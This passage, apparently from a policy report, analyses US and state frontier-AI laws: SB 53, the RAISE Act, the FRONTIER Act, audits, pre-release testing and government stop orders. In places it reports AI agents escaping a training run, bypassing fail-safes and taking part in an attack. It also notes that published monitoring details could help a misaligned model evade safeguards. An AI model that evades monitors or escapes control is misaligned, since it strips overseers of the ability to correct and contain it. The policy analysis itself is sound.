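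Lawmakers could bring back delays by letting private groups sue over weak reports, or by allowing a release only after somebody has judged the report adequate. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, came closer to this than SB 53 did. ZwillGen lists pre-training safety procedures among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out. OpenAI's proposal for federal testing before release would also cause a delay, though a deadline would limit it. Yearly audits need not delay releases if they examine what a company has already done.

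The protection is incomplete because other laws still apply. California is using its general business and nuisance laws to seek a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. A company that feared such lawsuits might write longer and more defensive reports, as federal agencies did.

### What a report could give away

A detailed risk assessment would interest a developer's competitors. It might reveal a new training run months before release, or show that the company had moved much of its computing power from serving customers to internal research. A competitor that learned either of these things might speed up its own research.

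Attackers would look for other details, such as how the company monitors its models and which tricks have gotten past its filters. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use the same information to evade its safeguards. A model could learn this information if it were published, because developers train models on large amounts of public text.

The R Street Institute column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The column then discloses that ChatGPT largely wrote the paragraphs containing this warning, although the columnist agrees with them. It gives no example of a company losing a secret. The danger is still real in principle, and lawmakers have taken it seriously.

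SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from public documents and keeps their summaries of risks from internal model use confidential. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. New York's original RAISE Act allowed "appropriate redactions" to protect public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information and the privacy of employees or customers, according to the National Law Review.

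Confidential filing moves some of the risk to the agency that receives the documents. The Commerce Department planned to have companies notify it by email, and CCIA asked for a more secure method, a promise to collect no more data than necessary, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. CCIA's concern was reasonable, because an agency that held the secrets of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

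This secrecy makes it harder for the public to check what companies claim. Suppose a developer reports that its biology filter "performed well" but redacts the fact that the filter failed three times in 1,000 attempts. An outside researcher could not estimate how many failures to expect across millions of requests, or notice that another company's filter failed one-tenth as often.

Companies can often protect a secret without hiding this much. The developer could publish the number of attempts and failures while withholding the wording that got past the filter. It could also delay publishing some facts until competitors could no longer gain much from them. Officials can encourage this by asking developers to justify each redaction.

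### A list of what to disclose about internal models

State laws require summaries of the risks from internal use but barely specify what those summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues at the Berkeley organisation MATS Research tried to specify this in April 2026. They focus on models that do "privileged" work inside a developer, such as writing its code, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining important systems. They include models that customers can also use, such as a public chatbot that helped to build its successor, whereas many other researchers study only models that stay inside the company.

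They divide the information into four categories and suggest how to handle the risks of disclosing each.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main worry | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are much more capable, their scores on a few tests, and their share of the computing power used to run models internally | Competitors learn the company's strategy and speed up | Inform regulators first and publish later, or give relative figures |
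| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems experts review | Competitors learn the company's methods, and the public may be alarmed | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls, attempts to defeat them, and results of misalignment tests | Attackers learn about weaknesses | Describe the measures generally and send details through secure channels |
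| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, responses to worrying behaviour, and how the company reviews its rules | The report reveals poor management | Let outsiders review the details confidentially |

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe its training methods without helping an attacker, but a precise description of its monitoring system could show someone how to evade it.

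Companies already publish some information about their internal use of AI. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. A company that can publish that figure can probably also give a rough estimate of how much work its internal models do.

For companies unwilling to answer every question, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four disclosures:

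- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- how much of the work on its training systems human experts review, and how they review it

The first of these would have been especially useful before the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI later admitted to gaps in its monitoring. But it is unclear whether the framework would have covered the agents involved. OpenAI was testing them rather than using them in its research or systems, so they might not have counted as internally deployed. A state that adopted the list would need to extend it to models being tested.

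Charnock and colleagues propose a new report after every significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because companies publish system cards only when they release a model. They also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to match the length of the report to the size of the change. If little had changed since the last report, the company could mostly confirm that its earlier safety case still applied. This would address CCIA's complaint about repeating detailed reports when nothing is new.

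The paper does not estimate the time, staff or money that reporting would require. It predicts that most of the burden will come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, and that later reports will take fairly few resources. That seems reasonable for a company that already publishes system cards. But some of the suggested tests could be expensive. RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which measures programming, both need substantial computing power and are hard to run reliably.

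The paper is less convincing when it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published safety frameworks create a written record that officials can use if a company's claims turn out to be false. It also acknowledges that a company might avoid examining its own practices too closely if it had to disclose what it found. If the company never looked, the record would contain no false statement for officials to use.

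Reports are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A questionnaire would not have revealed them, because Anthropic did not know they existed.

### The case against state rules

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has made one of the most detailed cases against state AI laws. Writing for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some of these laws impose costs across the country that far exceed their benefits to the states that pass them. They focus on two bills then pending, a California bill on algorithmic discrimination and an early version of the RAISE Act.

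Their constitutional argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. They point out that a start-up could train a model in Seattle, never do business in New York, and become liable because somebody else used the model in New York. A developer of open models, which anyone can download, would find such use particularly hard to prevent.

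Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that paperwork favours large companies. Google can assign a legal team to a new requirement, while a start-up may not have a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. They add that a small developer forced to study catastrophic risks might neglect routine safety problems that affect more people.

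These are serious objections to a broad law. They apply much less to SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish some basic facts and report serious incidents, but these duties are much lighter than the audits and impact assessments that Perault and Ramaswamy had in mind.

The cost to interstate trade also looks modest compared with that in the leading recent case. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Four justices would have struck it down, partly because it raised prices by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in total. If ten AI developers spent $5 million each, the total would be $50 million, less than a fifth of even the lower figure. Courts weigh more than money, so the comparison does not settle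 the legal question.

State laws differ, for example in their deadlines for reporting incidents, and this adds to developers' work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's regulator can write new rules itself, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. The two laws could therefore diverge further. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought New York's 2026 amendment might make it easier to comply in several states, but another firm, Wiley, called the result "another unique state standard".

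A developer can deal with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one everywhere, although its first reports would then contain less. Different secrecy rules are harder to reconcile, because the state with the weakest rules would limit how much protection developers had in all the others. If California kept internal-use summaries confidential and another state published them, competitors and attackers could read the published version.

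The R Street column complains more broadly that new laws "often suffocate ideas a little at a time", but concedes that most of the AI bills in California's 2025 session were manageable for the industry.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. On August 22, 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

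Engadget called this a "surprising 180" and wrote that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. According to Diario TI, the 2025 letter did not mention SB 53 by name, so OpenAI changed its emphasis but did not formally withdraw an objection to that law. In 2026 the company began promoting what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis of a national standard.

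One explanation for OpenAI's support is that the law costs the company very little. It already tests its models and publishes system cards, and $5 million a year would hardly affect it. It had also begun to strengthen its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so a new requirement might add little to what it was already doing. But three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the July 2025 draft of the law, which included outside audits and penalties of up to $10 million.

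A less flattering explanation is that regulation keeps competitors out. A company that has already paid for an elaborate monitoring system gains an advantage if the law makes everyone else buy one. Perault and Ramaswamy worry about this kind of protectionism. The explanation is weaker for SB 53, because its revenue threshold leaves the competitors least able to afford compliance with few duties. Companies just above the threshold are more exposed to the disadvantage.

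OpenAI had other reasons to ask for a stronger law in August. It had disclosed the attack a month earlier, and supporting new rules might repair its reputation or give it some influence over how legislators wrote them. Its motives matter less than how California drafts the change. A monitoring requirement would do little to protect OpenAI from start-ups if it applied only to large developers, but extending it to every frontier developer could cost a small company a far larger share of its revenue than anything now in SB 53.

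## Whether disclosure is enough, and the stronger duties proposed

OpenAI's request would add monitoring to SB 53, but a developer could still truthfully report a grave risk and then lawfully release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, made this objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* in November 2025. ARI argued that nothing in the law requires a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model that customers already use.

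Suppose a developer finds that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that its filter misses one in 50 such requests. Its framework says only that it will weigh the risks of each release against the benefits. If the developer publishes both findings and decides to release the model, it has complied with SB 53. If the framework had ruled out the release, the developer would be breaking the law, but it could have published a weaker framework first. It would have had to give reasons for the change but would not have needed anyone's approval.

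ARI also complained that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and no power to respond to an emergency. It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, which has since been replaced. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that an independent party should have to decide whether a frontier model is safe before the public can use it. He cites the United States' existing vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example of independent approval, because American manufacturers certify their own cars and the government relies on later checks and recalls. But carmakers certify against federal standards, whereas an AI developer in California writes its own standards.

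### What evidence would justify the next step

Supporters can accept most of this. The American Enterprise Institute's report and Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, both treat disclosure as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but SB 53 names no finding that would trigger stronger duties.

California began a second step in 2026, when Governor Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 after the Hugging Face attack. No published risk assessment is known to have prompted the order. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack, and the evidence came from the victim and later investigations. Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that the law was less than a year old and that its definition of an incident is easy to widen.

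Legislators could agree in advance on what would trigger stricter rules. One trigger could be an independent test that contradicts a filed assessment, or an incident that the developer had rated as very unlikely. These would be better triggers than a developer's own report that a model has crossed a high capability threshold and that its safeguards might not hold, because developers would have a reason to avoid writing a report that brought stricter rules. If outsiders repeated a sample of assessments for several years and reached the same conclusions, that would be evidence against stricter rules.

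Both kinds of evidence require independent testing, which SB 53 does not mandate. A law that requires only disclosure may therefore not produce the evidence needed to judge whether disclosure is enough.

### Audits, state standards and federal bills

A stronger law has to specify who sets the safety standard, who checks developers against it, and who can stop a release. Illinois has changed only who checks developers, by requiring yearly audits from 2028. An auditor can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but companies still set their own commitments.

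In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for private "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that he ordered agencies to implement both laws faster. In the same order, he asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to admit verifiers to their laboratories and have their risk assessments verified, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

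The experts' advice went much further than SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. They also want the state to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Verifiers would turn the standards into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

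None of these proposals is law. California legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that its duties increase with a company's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, would also need an auditor to certify that it followed its own framework.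 A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate.

King compares the lighter audit to glancing at an essay to confirm that the student answered the question, and the heavier one to judging whether the argument is sound. He also finds a gap in requiring a company to pass both the revenue and the spending tests, since one that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would not count as large, let alone very large.

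The FRONTIER Act would let private verifiers decide what counts as adequate safety, within licensing rules set by Commerce. King considers this a strength, since specialists can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, would let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. ARI has the better argument here, because how much catastrophic risk the public should bear is a political question as well as a technical one, though the government would need enough expertise to answer it.

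In September, Senate negotiators considered a "duty of care" that would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. This would directly answer ARI's objection to SB 53. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof and sent government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Business Standard. Reuters could not establish what would have counted as "reasonable". The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

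| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody routinely | No stop power | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor, yearly | No approval step | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, but for auditors rather than models | Verifiers and registered auditors | No stop power in the published descriptions | Signed; agencies are implementing them |
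| California experts' recommendations | The state | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | State officials, with court review afterwards | Need legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with a verifier judging adequacy at the largest companies | Auditors or verifiers; the largest developers choose their own | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
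| Anthropic's draft bill | Press accounts mention no government safety standard | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Circulating among lawmakers |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials at first, then a court | A proposal, with no bill text |
| OpenAI's federal testing plan | The developer explains why the remaining risk is acceptable | CAISI, plus yearly auditors | Nobody | A proposal |
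| Third Way's mandatory vetting | Congress would have to decide | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The vetting body | A proposal |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside audits are the least disputed of the stronger duties. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates support them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. Who should hire the auditor is more disputed.

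The FRONTIER Act lets a very large developer choose its own verifier. King expects competition to keep quality high, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That gives verifiers a reason to be quick and knowledgeable, but not strict. The pressure to be strict would come mainly from the Commerce Department, which could revoke the licence of a biased or careless verifier.

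Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer could still decline to rehire an evaluator that wrote a harsh one.

Even an unpaid evaluator can be under pressure if it depends on a company for access to its next model. Rif Saurous of METR, which did its work on Claude Opus 5.5 unpaid, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

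California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which could prevent developers from choosing lenient ones. For example, if two of ten licensed auditors are lenient and developers know which ones, a developer can hire a lenient auditor every time. If officials assign auditors at random, the developer has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one for any given review, and a less than 1% chance of getting one three times in a row.

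Having the state assign auditors has its own problems. An official might choose an auditor with no expertise in biology, or favour one with political connections. Few organisations can do this work, so a random draw might include only two or three names. Auditors who know they will get work anyway may also have less reason to improve.

ARI would introduce assignment gradually. At first, government examiners would do all the work, partly through a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Once enough qualified verifiers existed, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. Eventually, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the two reached markedly different conclusions, the regulator would investigate.

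Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI also wants to cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any single developer, but the industry is too small for a very low cap. If five developers paid equal fees, a verifier that worked for all five would still get 20% of its fees from each.

### Testing that cannot block a release

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. Officials could still learn of risks that the developer might have missed or played down. They could then warn hospitals or power companies, or use other laws if the danger were serious enough. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was criticising an early White House plan, but her objection also applies here. If CAISI advised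 against a release and the company went ahead, officials would know more than they do under SB 53 but would still have no direct way to stop it.

OpenAI's plan sets a deadline after which a developer may release its model even if the agency has not finished testing it. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means that an underfunded agency lets models through untested. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each of which needs the EU code's 20 business days per model, and three models arrive on the same day. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI released three between them on September 22. The teams finish the first two models after four weeks. If the deadline is 30 calendar days, the third gets two days of testing before its developer can release it.

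CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. Sexton wants at least $100 million, the amount an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised. A deadline is therefore reasonable only if Congress funds the testers well enough to meet it. Congress could also let CAISI extend the deadline once if a test produced an alarming result, so that a developer would gain nothing by submitting a model when the testers were busiest.

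### Stop orders and the role of judges

Several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency without requiring approval for every release. They differ mainly on whether a judge must agree first.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule, but Commerce would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to halt the model. No other department or official could stop the model, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

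ARI's plan falls between these. An order from a senior official would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court quickly considered the case, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. California's experts would also let an order take effect immediately, with judicial review afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

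Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department's export controls shut off two of its models for 18 days in June. Sexton writes that another company had found a way around one model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. A court hearing would at least have forced it to present evidence.

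The cost of a mistaken order depends on how long it lasts. For a product that earns $2 billion a year, a 72-hour halt would cost about $16 million in sales, and an 18-day halt about $100 million. Those losses are small compared with a catastrophe, so there is a strong case for letting officials act first and explain themselves to a judge within days. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect better against political misuse, but could be too slow if a model were already attacking other systems.

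Even an immediate order might be too slow for that. In September, OpenAI allegedly took two hours to stop a training run from which an agent had escaped. Tom's Hardware reports that another agent bypassed several fail-safes until staff intervened manually. California's experts also want developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, because an order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

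The requirement that a catastrophe be imminent also leaves much of ARI's original objection unanswered. A model with an unreliable pathogen filter is a serious danger, but nobody would know of a particular attack about to happen, so a judge might reasonably refuse to stop the release. Sexton makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which never requires anyone to decide before a model is released whether to block it.

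Anthropic's position seems to have narrowed. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). According to press accounts, Anthropic's draft bill would allow a halt only for an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The company says the draft reflects the policy framework it has promoted since June and would also require developers to test their models and publish the findings (The Business Times, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

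### Approval before release

An approval requirement fully answers ARI's objection, because a developer that reported a grave risk would need someone else's approval to release the model. But releases would have to wait for that approval, which removes the main advantage supporters claim for reporting, that it does not delay releases.

The industry may be less opposed to this than supporters of light rules assume. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from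 breaking the world*. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft.

These executives had just seen Washington shut down a competitor's models without warning, so they may have been comparing approval with the risk of a sudden shutdown rather than with freedom to release. ARI claims that the Trump administration now regularly blocks frontier releases using criteria it has not specified. If so, an open process with a fixed timetable could make releases more predictable.

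How long companies wait for approval depends heavily on how many testers the government has. With the two testing teams in the earlier example, an approval system would make the developer of the third model wait eight weeks instead of four. If the model would earn an extra $2 billion a year, the extra four weeks would again cost the developer about $150 million, more than the annual budget Sexton wants for CAISI. Hiring more testers would cost much less than the delays caused by having too few.

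Money would not solve every problem. Regulators tend to be cautious because they usually get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. Sexton acknowledges that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while frontier developers release models every few months. He also worries that a future White House could use control over releases for purposes unrelated to safety. Licensed private verifiers might be faster and more independent of politicians, but they might also be less independent of developers and would have more difficulty getting access to classified information about threats.

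Approval could also give the public too much confidence, since tests can miss rare failures and models can become more dangerous after release. Sexton therefore wants approvals to be reversible and testing to continue afterwards. He would also give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so they could repair weaknesses before attackers could use the model to find them.

### Compelled speech

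The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The number of times a safety filter failed in testing should count as such information, but a developer's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable might not.

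In two preliminary rulings in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found that state reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law requiring online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, but the court did not think confidentiality removed the problem. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

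A developer could argue that a risk assessment likewise forces it to express opinions on a controversial subject. California could reply, with good reason, that the two earlier laws made companies give views on other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the company's own product. The state also has a very strong interest in preventing mass casualties. How courts would apply the 2024 decisions to SB 53 is unsettled.

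The argument against disclosure would be stronger if a state added harmful manipulation to the list of risks, as ARI's blueprint and the EU code do. Requiring a company to assess whether its model spread political propaganda would be much closer to the social media cases.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger by asking for test methods, numbers of attempts and failure rates, and by relying less on the developer's opinions. They can also regulate conduct directly, for example by requiring a developer to be able to shut down its model or to protect the weights from theft. Such rules mainly require action rather than speech, and in this respect some stronger duties may be easier to defend in court than public reporting.

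### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a valid federal law that conflicts with them, which is called pre-emption. A president generally cannot do so by order alone. In December 2025 Trump nevertheless directed several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding federal funds from states that had them. Governors and members of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

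The funds at stake included part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 53 remains in force.

Congress has also been reluctant to pre-empt state AI regulation. The Senate once rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). When Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

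The FRONTIER Act narrowed this to rules on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. King describes the bill as blocking new state laws on those subjects, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Trahan's office is right, California's SB 53 could lose most of its force.

The case for a single national law is strongest for the most capable models. Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, argues that developing them is plainly interstate commerce and a matter of national security. A single federal agency could also use classified intelligence and hire experts that three state offices would otherwise compete for. But Congress might replace the state laws with something weaker and then fail to update it. In September,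 ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Under ARI's blueprint, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only less stringent state laws. She may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models.

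The November elections improved such a bill's chances of passing Congress but not of being signed. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The current FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
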